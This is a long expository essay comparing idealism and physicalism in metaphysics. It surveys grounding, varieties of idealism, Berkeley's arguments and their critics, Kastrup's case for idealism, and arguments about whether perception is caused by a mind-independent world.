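# Idealism and Physicalism: Is the World Made of Experience, or Is Experience Caused by the World?

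## What do idealism and physicalism disagree about?

Idealism and physicalism are rival theories in metaphysics, the branch of philosophy that studies what exists and what it is fundamentally like. Physicalism, which older texts call materialism, is the view that all concrete facts, including those about conscious experience, hold in virtue of physical facts. Idealism is the view that all concrete facts hold in virtue of mental facts, usually facts about experience. Experience, or consciousness, means what it is like for someone to see, feel or think, such as the look of a colour or the ache of a tooth.

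Suppose a person looks at a blue cup on a desk. According to physicalists, light bounces off the glaze, enters the eye and sets off activity in the brain, and the person sees blue. The cup was there first, and the experience is an effect of it. According to idealists, the cup itself consists of experiences, such as its blue look, its smoothness and its weight in the hand, or of some other kind of experience that may belong to no human being. Either way, they hold that nothing non-mental underlies the cup.

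### Causing and constituting

The debate is hard to follow without distinguishing between causing something and constituting it. Metaphysicians now study the constitutive relation under the name "grounding". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* (2014) opens with truck drivers who are on strike in virtue of picketing. For these drivers on this occasion, being on strike consists in picketing, though other strikers might instead slow the work down by following every safety rule to the letter. The picketing does not cause the strike, which was caused by earlier events, such as how the employer handled payroll deductions and benefits. In the same way, grains of sand make up a heap, and the bonds between a bowl's atoms make it brittle. An ordinary cause comes before its effect and can be over by the time the effect arrives, whereas what constitutes a thing has to be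 there for as long as the thing is.

A physicalist holds that the cup causes the experience, by way of light and nerves, and that the experience consists in something physical, most obviously brain activity. Only the second, constitutive claim is distinctive of physicalism, since a dualist, who thinks experience is something over and above the physical, can agree that the cup causes it. The idealist also makes a constitutive claim, but in the opposite direction, holding that facts about the cup consist in facts about experience.

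The claims that the world consists of experience and that the world causes our experience do not strictly contradict each other, and some idealists accept both. If a cup consists of a universal mind's experience, it may still cause the separate experience of a person looking at it. But idealists who think the cup is nothing beyond the ways it looks and feels to people can hardly accept both claims, because the cup would then have to cause the same appearances it consists of.

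In *Idealism and the Mind-Body Problem*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines physicalism as the thesis that physical facts ground all concrete facts, and idealism as the thesis that mental facts ground all concrete facts. The word "concrete" excludes mathematics, since few physicalists want to claim that 7 + 5 = 12 in virtue of something physical, and few idealists want to claim that it does so in virtue of something mental. A mental fact here is one wholly about mental properties. Chalmers concentrates on experience but leaves room for unconscious mental states.

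The word "all" is needed because grounding can be partial. Picketing only partly grounds a strike, because the picketers must also work for the company. An idealist must hold that mental facts are sufficient grounds on their own. Someone who thought that the cup's colour consisted in experience but its shape did not would hold a mixed view. So would someone who thought that every particle has experience but the space between particles is non-mental, though Chalmers grants that this view is close enough to idealism to be interesting.

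### The same cup and the same physics

Both sides can accept that the cup exists, that it is solid, and that hot coffee cools in it. Physicalism is a thesis about everything, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) compares to the ancient Greek philosopher Thales's thesis that everything is water. Physicalists accept that there are living things, thoughts and societies, but hold that these too are physical, or exist in virtue of what is physical. Idealists likewise accept that there are cups and planets, but hold that these are mental, or exist in virtue of what is mental. In *Idealism and panpsychism*, the German philosopher Uwe Meixner (2016) regards several charges against idealism as mere prejudice, including that idealists deny the existence of the physical, that the things we bump into prove them wrong, and that they cannot accept science.

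He is right about these three, at least as far as the cup goes. Saying what a thing consists of doesn't deny that it exists, just as chemists didn't deny that water exists when they found that it consists of hydrogen and oxygen. Physicists characterise the cup's mass by how much the cup resists a push and how strongly the earth attracts it. A set of scales will give the same reading whether the cup is entirely non-mental or consists of experience. The idealist can therefore accept all of physics as a description of how the cup behaves, and dispute only the further claim that the cup is non-mental.

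Idealists and physicalists accept the same sofas, rivers and stars, but they disagree about whether the physical world explains minds or minds explain it. Graham Oppy, a critic of idealism, lists each side's commitments in parallel in a chapter summarised in Adam Taylor's review of the 2017 collection *Idealism*. Oppy's "naturalist" (roughly a physicalist) thinks that minds appeared late in the history of the universe and in few places, and that neural and other biological processes explain them. His idealist thinks that minds are not confined to late times or few places, and that their contents explain whatever seems not to be mental.

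Oppy then argues that the naturalist posits less, because the idealist accepts all the sofas and rivers and adds a supernatural mind and a mind for every minded organism. Taylor replies that a naturalist needs at least three basic kinds of thing (spacetime, some properties, and sets), while an idealist needs one, experiencing minds. Neither count is very convincing. Oppy counts the sofa and the experience as separate items in the idealist's theory, but on the idealist's view the sofa is nothing beyond the experience. Also, not every idealist believes in a supernatural mind. Taylor counts properties and sets for the naturalist but not for the idealist, although minds have properties too, and an idealist who does mathematics has as much use for sets as anyone.

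### Varieties of idealism

Idealists disagree among themselves on whether the cup depends on being observed. Chalmers calls those who think it does anti-realist idealists. George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century Irish philosopher and bishop, held an early version of this view, with the slogan *esse est percipi*, "to be is to be perceived". On this view, for the cup to be blue and on the desk is for it to appear so, or for some closely related appearances to occur. If the cup is in a shut drawer, an anti-realist may say that it would appear to anyone who opened the drawer. That is roughly the position of phenomenalists, who think that physical things are possibilities, or standing tendencies, for experiences to occur.

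Realist idealists think that the cup exists whether or not any of us is looking, and would exist even if there had never been any people, though its nature is surprising. Chalmers explains how they differ from anti-realist idealists by asking what it takes for there to be a cup on the desk. For the realist idealist, it takes something that fills a certain structural role, which includes reflecting light in a particular way, resisting the fingers and holding coffee. That experience fills this role is a further claim, and perhaps a contingent one. The experiences need not be of a cup, or of anything like a cup, because they fill the role through their relations to one another. For the anti-realist, whether there is a cup depends instead on what the experiences are experiences of.

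Anti-realist and realist idealists tend to start from different problems. Anti-realists usually begin with the worry that we can know nothing beyond appearances, and conclude that there is nothing beyond them to know. Realists more often begin with the problem of how consciousness fits into nature, and propose idealism almost as a scientific hypothesis. Chalmers thinks that the familiar objections to idealism mostly apply to the anti-realist kind, and that philosophers have not examined realist idealism as carefully. This is a fair point about the literature, but it does not show that realist idealism would withstand closer examination.

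Idealists can disagree about whose experience the cup consists in, and Chalmers sorts their answers by size. Micro-idealists would say that it is the experience of fundamental microscopic entities such as quarks and photons. The closest historical figure is Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who around 1700 described a world consisting of "monads", simple mind-like substances, although some of his monads may be larger than particles. Chalmers knows of no philosopher who is fully committed to micro-idealism, but among living philosophers Luke Roelofs comes closest. Macro-idealists, such as the contemporary philosopher Michael Pelczar, say that it is the experience of middle-sized beings, meaning humans and perhaps other animals. Cosmic idealists say that the experience belongs to the universe as a whole or to some other single cosmic entity, such as a god. Bernardo Kastrup defends a version of this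 view. An idealist can also combine these positions, as Berkeley does by treating both human minds and God's mind as basic.

Macro-, micro- and cosmic idealism can each be realist or anti-realist in principle, but in practice macro-idealists are mostly anti-realists, and realist idealists mostly hold micro or cosmic views. Chalmers also separates idealists who think every experience must have a subject, someone or something that has it, from those who think experience can exist without one.

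Martin Korth, in *Two comments on Chalmers classification of idealism*, objects to sorting idealists by the size of the minds they treat as basic. He argues that traditional idealists mainly wanted to make room for things that have no location, such as goodness and numbers, and thought that space itself arose from something non-spatial, so asking whether the basic minds are small or large is the wrong question. In support, Korth adds that Chalmers's own historical examples never fit neatly into one category. This seems correct as history, but Chalmers set out to compare answers to the mind-body problem, and anyone who says that a cup on a desk consists of experience still has to say whose experience it is, or at least which experience. The classification is useful for that purpose even if Hegel would not have described his own view in its terms.

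### Neighbouring views

Dualists hold that physical facts and facts about experience are both basic, so the cup is one kind of thing and the experience of blue is another. Panpsychists think that some or all of the fundamental physical things have experience, and they are idealists only if they also think that those things have no basic properties except mental ones. Neutral monists think that the basic stuff of the world is in itself neither mental nor physical, and that both cups and experiences derive from it.

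All of these are alternatives to idealism, but three other claims are easy to mistake for it. One is solipsism, the view that only my own mind exists. The eighteenth-century German philosopher Christian Wolff seems to have been the first to use "idealism" as a label for classifying philosophers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Idealism* (2015), he divided idealists into "egoists", who think that they alone are real, and "pluralists", who admit other minds. Solipsists are thus a peculiar sort of idealist, and an idealist need not be a solipsist. Berkeley, for example, did not doubt that other people had minds. An idealist can hold that the cup consists of your experiences as well as mine, or of experience that belongs to neither of us.

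Immanuel Kant's transcendental idealism is harder to classify. In the 1780s Kant argued that space and time are features of how our minds represent things, not of things as they are in themselves. The cup as we know it, with its shape and its place on the desk, therefore depends in part on us. Yet Kant also insisted that things in themselves exist independently of our representations and cannot be reduced to them or to the minds that have them. The encyclopedia entry concludes that he is an idealist about space and time but a realist about the existence of something other than minds. Chalmers sets Kant's position aside because it is at most idealism about the part of reality that we can know. A physicalist could not accept Kant's account of space, but that account does not imply that the world consists of experience.

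Thomas Hofweber (2023), in *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, defends a "conceptual idealism" that is further away still. He distinguishes reality as the totality of things from reality as the totality of facts. He holds that things, including cups, are completely independent of us, while facts are not, because our minds constrain which facts there can be, although they do not construct them. Taylor describes an earlier statement of the idea in terms of representation: what facts can obtain may depend on what facts we are able, in principle, to represent. On this view the cup does not consist of experience, but no fact about it can lie forever beyond the reach of human thought. Matti Eklund's (2025) review, also titled *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, explains that Hofweber supports this mainly with an argument about language. A physicalist could consistently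 agree with Hofweber about what things consist of.

### From Yogacara to the present

Idealism is much older than its name. Buddhists of the Yogacara school, which arose in India in the first centuries of the common era, wrote texts that many readers take to deny a world outside consciousness. Specialists still dispute this reading. Chalmers notes that some scholars read Yogacara as a claim about what exists, and others as a claim about what we can know. Many Buddhists were not idealists, but Buddhist thinkers generally deny that there is a self, so a Buddhist idealist might naturally hold that experience needs no subject.

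The standard example in modern Europe is Berkeley, who held that only minds and their ideas exist, a view he called immaterialism, never idealism. After Kant, idealism grew in Germany with Johann Gottlieb Fichte, Friedrich Schelling and Georg Wilhelm Friedrich Hegel. In the later nineteenth century it took hold in Britain, where F. H. Bradley and J. M. E. McTaggart were leading figures, and in America with Josiah Royce. T. L. S. Sprigge (1998), in *Idealism*, describes it as the dominant philosophy of the United States and Britain in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

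The turn against idealism began in Cambridge, where G. E. Moore published "The Refutation of Idealism" in 1903. Bertrand Russell made a similar argument in 1912. Both accused idealists of confusing the act of perceiving with the object perceived. Seeing a cup is a mental act, but that does not make the cup mental. Despite his title, Moore claimed only to have refuted the arguments for idealism. "Reality may be spiritual, for all I know," he wrote, and added that he hoped it was. Later readers overlooked this limit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on idealism reports that English-speaking philosophers still regard idealist leanings with reservation. The logical positivists, who distrusted all metaphysics, weakened idealism further. It "declined, without dying", as Sprigge put it. He was one of the few who kept defending it, along with John Foster, who published *The Case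 for Idealism* in 1982.

Idealism has had a modest revival since about 2007, when Robert Adams published a defence of it. Foster published another in 2008, and Pelczar's book followed in 2015. Tyron Goldschmidt and Kenneth Pearce edited the 2017 collection that Taylor reviewed, with the stated aim of correcting the "unjustified neglect" of the view. Chalmers links the revival, which he describes only as "stirrings", to the study of consciousness. He recalls hearing as a graduate student that one starts as a materialist, becomes a dualist, then a panpsychist, and ends up as an idealist. He suggests that philosophers of mind as a group have followed a similar route: materialism rose in the 1950s and 1960s, dualists answered in the 1980s and 1990s, and panpsychism flourished in the 2000s. The hard problem, the question of why physical processes are accompanied by experience at all, drove these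 changes.

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveys professional philosophers about their views. In its most recent *Survey Results*, from 2020, 1,764 people answered a question on the external world. Of these, 79.5 per cent accepted or leaned towards non-sceptical realism, the view that there is a world outside the mind and that we can know about it, while 6.6 per cent favoured idealism and 5.4 per cent scepticism. On the mind, 51.9 per cent of 1,733 respondents favoured physicalism and 32.1 per cent non-physicalism. Even if every physicalist in the sample was also a realist about the external world, more than a quarter of the respondents were realists who did not endorse physicalism, so being confident that a cup is really there does not settle what a philosopher thinks the cup, or the experience of it, consists in.

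The survey is a poor way to count idealists, however. On the mind question, they had to choose the same non-physicalist answer as dualists and panpsychists. A separate question on consciousness listed five theories, none of them idealism. Chalmers, who ran the surveys with David Bourget, has criticised his own wording of the external-world question. "Idealism, skepticism, or non-skeptical realism" leaves no single answer for a realist idealist, who believes both that the cup is out there and that it consists of experience. He was discussing the 2009 survey, in which 4.3 per cent chose idealism. He doubted that a better question would have raised the figure much, since only 0.4 per cent had given more than one answer. The 2020 survey used the same wording, and about 1.2 per cent of respondents, some twenty people, endorsed idealism together with another of the listed answers. PhilPapers advises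 against comparing the headline results of the two years, because the populations and the rules for answering differed.

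## Why have philosophers held that the world depends on experience?

The best-known arguments for idealism start from perception. People know about the cup on a desk only because it looked or felt a certain way to somebody, and some philosophers have concluded from this that the cup consists of such experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on idealism credits Royce with clearly distinguishing epistemological from metaphysical idealism. The first is a theory of our knowledge that stresses how much of it is subjective, and the second is a theory of what the world is like, however we come to know it. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, so an argument from perception needs something to connect them. Berkeley tried to connect them in three ways.

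### Perceiving only ideas

Berkeley, in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), uses the word "idea" for anything directly present to a mind, such as a colour, a smell or a feeling of cold. When certain ideas regularly come together, people give the group a single name. For Berkeley, an apple is a group made up of a certain colour, taste, smell, shape and firmness.

Berkeley argues that there is nothing more to a cup than what is perceived, partly from the meaning of the word "exist". When he says that his writing table exists, he means that he sees and feels it or, if he is out of his study, that he might perceive it if he were there or that some other mind is perceiving it now. He can find no further meaning in the word. But what a sentence means is different from how we would check it. Someone who says that the cup is in the drawer would check by opening the drawer,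 yet the claim is about where the cup is, and it could be true even if nobody ever opened the drawer again.

Commentators pay more attention to an argument that comes a few lines later, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Berkeley* sets out like this:

1. We perceive ordinary objects, such as houses and mountains.
2. We perceive only ideas.
3. Therefore ordinary objects are ideas.

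If cups are ideas, they can no more exist without a mind than a headache can.

The conclusion follows only if "perceive" means the same thing in both premises. Berkeley was attacking René Descartes and John Locke, who are usually read as indirect realists. Indirect realists think that we perceive a mind-independent world through inner representations that it causes. They can say that we perceive cups indirectly and perceive only ideas directly. Both premises are then true, but in different senses of "perceive", so nothing follows about what cups are. Similarly, a television viewer sees a tennis player and, in a stricter sense, sees only patches of light on a screen, but the player is not a patch of light.

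Berkeley can reply by using the strict sense throughout. Most people who have never studied philosophy would say that they see the cup itself, with nothing in between. At the end of his *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* (1713), Berkeley presents his own view as a combination of this ordinary opinion with the philosophers' opinion that we directly perceive only ideas. The argument is now valid, but its premises come from opposing views, and Berkeley has to refute the opponents of each. Indirect realists deny that we directly perceive cups. Naive realists, who think that the mind-independent object is itself part of the perceptual experience, deny that we directly perceive only ideas.

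Berkeley argues against naive realism in the *Dialogues*, where Philonous speaks for him. Philonous points out that the same thing can feel hot to one hand and cold to the other. A mind-independent object could not be both, and Philonous thinks it arbitrary to trust one hand over the other, or human eyes over those of other animals. He concludes that heat and colour belong to perceivers. He also argues that heat is indistinguishable from pain, which everyone agrees exists only in a mind. The encyclopedia's reply is that we may well be able to tell the heat from the pain, and that even if we could not, it is unclear why the point should extend to other qualities, since seeing blue, for example, is not usually painful.

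The argument from the two hands is better, but Berkeley admitted its limits in the *Treatise*. He wrote that variation in how a thing appears does not so much prove that it has no colour or shape as that our senses do not tell us which is the true one. A cup at one definite temperature will feel different to a warm hand and a cold one because the hands differ. So the whole argument rests on the premise that we perceive only ideas, and that premise still lacks a convincing defence against someone who never accepted it.

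### Can an idea resemble a cup?

Indirect realists do accept that premise, for direct perception, but they have to explain how an idea in the mind manages to represent a cup outside it. Berkeley assumes that they will appeal to resemblance, as if the idea were a portrait of the cup. His answer is that "an idea can be like nothing but an idea", which commentators call the likeness principle. It gives him this argument:

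1. An idea could represent a mind-independent cup only by resembling it.
2. An idea can resemble nothing but another idea.
3. Therefore no idea represents a mind-independent cup.

He supports the second premise by asking whether the cup that supposedly lies behind our ideas is itself perceivable. If it is, he says, it is an idea. If it is not, the realist must hold that a colour is like something invisible. The first half of this dilemma only repeats the claim that we perceive nothing but ideas. The second half has some force for blue, since it is hard to say how an invisible thing could resemble the blue look of the cup. It has less force for shape or size, because a visible thing can share a pattern with an invisible one. For example, a line on a chart climbs as a room gets warmer, although nobody can see a temperature.

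Berkeley knew his opponents would accept that colour exists only in the mind but deny that shape does. He answered that he could not form an idea of a body with a shape without also giving it a colour or some other sensory quality, so shape must exist where colour does, in the mind. But a geometer can define a cylinder without mentioning colour or feel, even if nobody can picture one with neither. And if a real cup does need some quality besides shape, that quality need not be the blue we see.

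Berkeley never explained in print why he thought ideas could resemble only ideas. *Why Can An Idea Be Like Nothing But Another Idea?* compares several reconstructions. According to Phillip Cummins, Berkeley thought that things can be alike only if they have qualities of the same kind, as red and blue things both have colours, and that the qualities we perceive cannot exist unperceived. Kenneth Winkler relies on an early notebook, in which Berkeley wrote that nobody can call two things alike until someone has compared them, and that the mind can compare only its own ideas. Todd Ryan starts from the same notebook but thinks Berkeley took resemblance itself to involve a mental act of comparison. The paper's own reconstruction draws on Berkeley's published work. On this reading, an idea has no intrinsic property that escapes the mind conceiving it, but an idea that resembled something non-mental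 would need an intrinsic property that no mind can conceive.

A realist can answer each of these arguments. Cummins's version assumes that perceived qualities cannot occur unperceived, which is the point in dispute. As for comparison, two pebbles on an unvisited beach can surely be the same size before anyone measures them. The paper's proposal depends on the claim that only ideas have intrinsic properties we can conceive of, and a realist who thinks she can conceive of the cup's own roundness will reject that claim.

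Even so, two of Berkeley's best-known critics, Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Mary Shepherd in the nineteenth, accepted the likeness principle. They could still reject his conclusion because it also requires a weaker premise, that representation requires resemblance. The word "cup" represents cups without resembling them, and an experience might represent a cup because the cup causes it. Berkeley objected that his opponents admitted they did not know how a body could act on a mind. This was a fair objection to Locke, who thought we had to attribute it to God's good pleasure, but it is less effective against a physicalist, who holds that seeing is itself a physical process.

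The principle may also have had a more limited purpose. *Resemblance, Representation and Scepticism* interprets it as part of an argument that matter cannot have qualities like those we perceive, not as a claim that we can know only our ideas. On that reading, a physicalist could agree that nothing outside the mind is blue in the way the cup looks blue, and still believe that the cup exists outside the mind.

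### Conceiving an unconceived tree

Berkeley was so confident of one argument that he was "content to put the whole upon this issue". If anyone could so much as conceive of a body existing outside a mind, he would concede that such bodies exist. An opponent might think this an easy test, because it seems simple to imagine trees in a park with nobody there. But, Berkeley replies, you are thinking of those trees yourself. Commentators call this the master argument, and it goes roughly as follows:

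1. To conceive of an unconceived tree, you must conceive of the tree.
2. A tree that you conceive of is not unconceived.
3. Therefore nobody can conceive of an unconceived tree.

Berkeley takes it to follow that unconceived trees are impossible.

The usual objection is that this confuses conceiving a tree with conceiving that the tree is conceived. Conceiving a tree requires a thinker, but the thinker need not be part of what is conceived. The encyclopedia attributes this diagnosis to George Pitcher, who distinguished what we think with from what we think about. Similarly, a painting needs a painter, but it can show a cup in a room with nobody in it.

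*The Bishop's Church* (Kearns 2021) discusses a second objection, from the logician A. N. Prior. Conceiving that there are trees nobody has ever thought of is different from picking out a particular tree and conceiving that nobody has thought of it. Only the second involves thinking of a particular tree. A person can be sure that some tree in Siberia has never crossed anyone's mind without having any particular tree in mind.

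Winkler reads Berkeley more charitably, as arguing that we cannot represent a thing's being unconceived because we could never experience that. But people understand many negative descriptions from their parts. They know what an unvisited island is because they know what a visit is and what "not" means.

Kearns offers a better repair. He suggests that the challenge is to conceive of a thing as unconceived and to be right about it, and that Berkeley was relying on a general principle about what minds can grasp:

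1. If a cup has or lacks some quality that can be thought of, then it is possible for some mind to conceive, correctly, that it does.
2. Suppose that there is a cup that nobody ever conceives of.
3. Then it is possible for some mind to conceive, correctly, that this cup is unconceived.
4. But a mind that did so would be conceiving of the cup, and would therefore be wrong.
5. So either there is no such cup, or the first premise is false.

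Kearns models this argument on a proof that the logician Alonzo Church devised and Frederic Fitch published in 1963. The proof shows that if every truth could be known, then every truth is known. Suppose some truth is unknown. Then "this is true and nobody knows it" is also a truth, but nobody could know that whole statement, because knowing the first half would make the second half false.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on the first premise. Kearns finds this premise plausible because sensible things are things that minds can grasp. But the argument itself gives a reason to think the premise has exceptions. A room can be silent even though nobody in it can truthfully say aloud that no one there is speaking. Similarly, it may be a fact that a cup is unconceived, even though this would stop being true as soon as anyone grasped it.

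If the first premise has no exceptions, then some mind, perhaps God's, thinks of every cup. Idealism doesn't follow, because thinking of a cup doesn't make it consist of thoughts. In the *Dialogues*, Hylas, who defends matter, supplies the missing step by agreeing that whatever we conceive is in the mind. He agrees too quickly, because having a friend in mind only means thinking about the friend, who may be in Portugal.

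### Stove's competition

In 1985 the Australian philosopher David Stove held a competition to find the worst argument in the world. James Franklin (2002), in *Stove's Discovery of the Worst Argument in the World*, reports that half the marks were for how bad the argument was and half for how many philosophers had endorsed it. Stove awarded himself the prize for the argument that we can know things only as they are related to us, or under our forms of perception and understanding, so we cannot know them as they are in themselves. He called the version in Berkeley's master argument "the Gem" and found it in many later idealists.

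In Stove's parody, we can eat oysters only insofar as they meet the conditions for being eaten, so we cannot eat them as they are in themselves. Another Australian, Alan Olding, shortened the pattern to "We have eyes, therefore we cannot see." The premise in each case is close to trivial, since nobody can know a thing except by some means of knowing. To reach the conclusion, one would have to show that the means distort or hide the thing. Franklin compares the mind to a pocket calculator that shows 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. The wiring explains the display, but so does the fact that 2 + 2 is 4, since engineers designed the wiring to follow arithmetic. Similarly, we may see the cup correctly even though we see it only by means of eyes and brains.

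The master argument deserves much of this criticism. *The Worst Argument in the World* (2017) defends it, tongue in cheek, as only the third or fourth worst. Berkeley's other arguments, whatever their faults, escape the charge, because "We perceive only ideas" is a substantial claim that many philosophers have denied, not a triviality.

Franklin doubts that the charge applies to Kant. Stove found a few small Gems in Kant's writing, but Kant's main arguments concern geometry, the activity involved in counting, and the contradictions he thought arise when we reason about the world as a whole. Toby Lovat (2017), in *The Loss of the Great Outdoors*, defends Kant against the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux, who blames him for cutting philosophy off from things in themselves. In Lovat's view, Meillassoux's own criticism relies on the Gem and misreads Kant's distinction between appearances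 and things in themselves.

Many living idealists do not argue in this way either. Helen Yetter-Chappell, in *Idealism Without God*, describes a blue cup on her desk as a bundle of sensory impressions from every possible viewpoint, all part of one vast unity of experience. She recommends this picture for its advantages, and says, for example, that it lets the cup's blueness literally be part of the mind of the person seeing it. She never infers that the cup is mental from the fact that we have to think about it with our minds. The idealists Chalmers describes who begin from the problem of consciousness do not make that inference either. Stove exposed a bad argument that some idealists have used, but he did not show that idealism depends on it.

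### What we are given and what we infer

Kastrup, the cosmic idealist, has a modern argument from knowledge that is more careful than the Gem. Kastrup, in *Conflating Abstraction with Empirical Observation*, denies that mind and matter are a pair of opposites that we know equally well. His case for preferring idealism comes to this:

1. We know our own experience directly.
2. Nobody observes matter outside experience. It is a hypothesis that we adopt to explain patterns in experience.
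3. Each step away from experience costs us some confidence, so we should take it only if we cannot explain the patterns otherwise.
4. Idealists can explain the patterns without matter.
5. Therefore we should prefer idealism.

The patterns Kastrup has in mind are that brain activity goes along with experience, that we all seem to share one world, and that this world doesn't change just because we wish it to. To explain them, we suppose that there is a cup outside our experience, shaped much like the one we see. We then give it properties that nobody perceives, such as mass and electric charge. Kastrup counts this as a second step away from experience.

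Feeling how solid the cup is does not seem to be direct evidence of anything beyond experience, though it is a natural objection to idealism. *On the Plausibility of Idealism* (Kastrup, 2017) discusses Samuel Johnson, the eighteenth-century writer who tried to refute Berkeley by kicking a stone, and argues that the hardness he felt was itself a quality of experience. Berkeley would also have expected the kick to hurt, so the pain does not count against his view.

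Perceptual illusions seem to challenge the idea that experience is what we know best. In the checker-shadow illusion, two identical grey squares on a chequerboard look different because one seems to lie in shadow. Kastrup replies that we also correct the illusion through experience, by watching one square move next to the other and seeing that they match. But this correction relies on the theoretical assumption that the square keeps its shade as it moves. We may be certain from experience how things look now, but we need assumptions even to know how a square looked a moment ago.

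Chris Fields makes a similar point in a reply printed with Kastrup's essay. He argues that we are given only momentary qualities, such as this pain or this green. On his view, we infer a lasting mind that holds experiences together, remembers them and compares them, much as we infer matter. If so, the first premise covers far less than Kastrup needs.

Even if we grant him the first two premises, they establish only a difference in certainty. In the 1840s astronomers inferred an unseen planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. They were surer of the irregularities than of the planet, but Neptune does not consist of irregularities. Likewise, a cup that we infer from its looks need not consist of looks. Berkeley himself argued that a mind with exactly your ideas, but no bodies to cause them, would have all the reasons you have for believing in bodies. At most this shows that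 you cannot be certain there is a mind-independent cup, and it leaves open whether there is one.

Kastrup partly accepts this. He says that his argument does not by itself imply idealism, and he leaves the fourth premise to other work. Yet he also compares matter and mind to ripples and water, on the grounds that matter is an abstraction that arises in the mind. Itay Shani replies that this confuses the concept of matter with matter itself, a mistake Moore and Russell had already accused Berkeley of making. The concept of a cup arises in someone's mind, but no one can drink from it. Shani adds that Descartes remained a dualist even though he accepted that we know mind better than matter.

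We are left with two hypotheses to compare. Kastrup concedes that everyone except a solipsist must infer something beyond direct experience. The physicalist infers a world that is different in kind from experience, while Kastrup infers that consciousness extends beyond any one person. He compares his inference to concluding that the earth continues past the horizon, and the physicalist's to adding a second, shadowy earth. His hypothesis has one advantage, which is that we know what experience is like and so have some grasp of what he is proposing. But when the cup is in the drawer, neither of us is having the experience that it supposedly consists of, and nobody has direct knowledge of either a universal consciousness or mind-independent matter.

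Having fewer kinds of thing is also only one way for a theory to be simple. Shani points out that a theory can have few basic ingredients but need a convoluted story to get from them to the familiar world, so the fourth premise has to be defended in detail. Franklin thinks that realists' most moderate reply is that a mind-independent world best explains experience, but he admits that philosophers understand this sort of inference too poorly to say exactly why Berkeley's explanation is worse.

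## Is perception caused by a world outside the mind?

Someone who sees a blue cup on a desk would probably say she sees it because it is there. The cup reflects light into her eyes, which causes her experience. Realist idealists can accept this explanation, so an argument from perception counts against all forms of idealism only if it shows that the cause is something other than experience.

Philosophers use the word "representationalism" for two theories. In this debate it means indirect realism, on which we perceive the cup by way of an inner representation. Many philosophers of mind instead use it for the theory that what it is like to see the cup depends on how the experience represents the world, for instance as containing something round and blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) calls this theory intentionalism and counts it as a form of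 direct realism. Just as a newspaper can report a flood without being wet, intentionalists think an experience can represent a blue cup without there being any blue thing in the mind for the person to perceive.

### From the glaze to the brain

The case for indirect realism begins with the chain of causes between a cup and our experience of it. The glaze reflects light, the lens of the eye focuses it on the retina, cells there turn it into electrical signals, and the optic nerve carries these towards the back of the brain, with the experience coming at the end. The cup never enters the head, but that is not enough by itself to show that we are directly aware only of its last effects. A photograph also depends on what happens at the camera's sensor, and it is still a photograph of the cup, not of the sensor.

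One possible reason to think we are aware of something other than the object itself is that the causal chain from object to experience takes time. The delay is tiny for a cup across the room, but light reaching a telescope from the Andromeda galaxy left more than two million years ago. If a star has exploded since its light left it, we can have an experience of it after it is gone. A thing that no longer exists can hardly be present to anyone now, so it seems we must be aware of something else.

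Maitzen (2014), in *How not to Argue from Science to Skepticism*, answers a sceptical version of this argument, on which the delay prevents us from knowing how anything is now. If the cup was blue a moment ago and still is, someone who sees it as blue sees it as it is, and cups behave predictably enough to make this reliable. He thinks it makes little sense to ask what the Andromeda galaxy is like "now", because relativity gives no single answer that holds for every observer. We can answer the indirect realist's version more simply by saying that we see the star as it was, which sounds odd only if we expect seeing to take no time.

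Illusions offer a second reason. A blue cup under an orange street lamp may look grey, and the argument from illusion would go like this:

1. Under the lamp, the cup looks grey to someone, although it is blue.
2. Whenever something looks grey to someone, she is directly aware of something that is grey.
3. The cup is not grey, so she is directly aware of something other than the cup.
4. Seeing the cup in daylight is the same kind of experience.
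5. Therefore she is never directly aware of the cup.

Twentieth-century philosophers called the grey item a "sense-datum", and most who believed in sense-data came to think of them as mental. The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which C. D. Broad defended by asking why a round penny seen at an angle should look elliptical, and not some other shape, if nothing elliptical is before the mind. But the angle determines the pattern of light that reaches the eye, which explains the elliptical look without an inner ellipse. French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, give a similar answer for a red car that looks orange under a street lamp. The person is aware of the same car and the same redness as in daylight, but the different conditions affect what the experience is like. The argument also has a gap after its third step, because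 even if she is directly aware of a grey item that is not the cup, she might be directly aware of the cup as well.

The argument from hallucination does not need the premise about greyness. It relies on imaginary perfect hallucinations, unlike those that drugs or illness produce. For example, a scientist might stimulate a person's brain so skilfully that the person seems to see a blue cup and cannot tell that anything is wrong.

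1. In this hallucination she is not directly aware of a mind-independent cup, because there isn't one.
2. Seeing a cup is fundamentally the same kind of experience as the hallucination.
3. Therefore, when she sees a cup, she is not directly aware of a mind-independent cup.

The causal chain does support the argument here. Either a real cup or the scientist's equipment could cause the same brain activity, and if the immediate cause is the same, the effect ought to be the same too. However, the conclusion is only about what she is not aware of. To reach indirect realism, we have to add that she is directly aware of something in both cases, and that this thing is mental. Intentionalists accept the argument but reject the addition. They compare experience to thought, since a person can think about Pegasus without there being any winged horse, inside or outside the mind.

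### Is the cup part of the experience?

Naive realists also accept that the cup exists outside the mind, but they say it is part of the experience. French and Phillips compare this to a car crash, which includes the car and could not have happened without it. On this view, a hallucination with no cup in it must be a different kind of event, even if the person having it could not tell the difference. J. L. Austin had pointed out that a bar of soap can look just like a lemon without being the same kind of thing.

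The shared brain activity is harder to explain away. According to the encyclopedia entry, M. G. F. Martin replies that the same immediate cause need not always produce the same kind of event, because some kinds of event also need other things to be in place. Two actors can exchange the same vows as a bride and groom without getting married. Likewise, Martin thinks, the brain activity that results in seeing a cup when one is in front of the person will result in something else when there isn't one.

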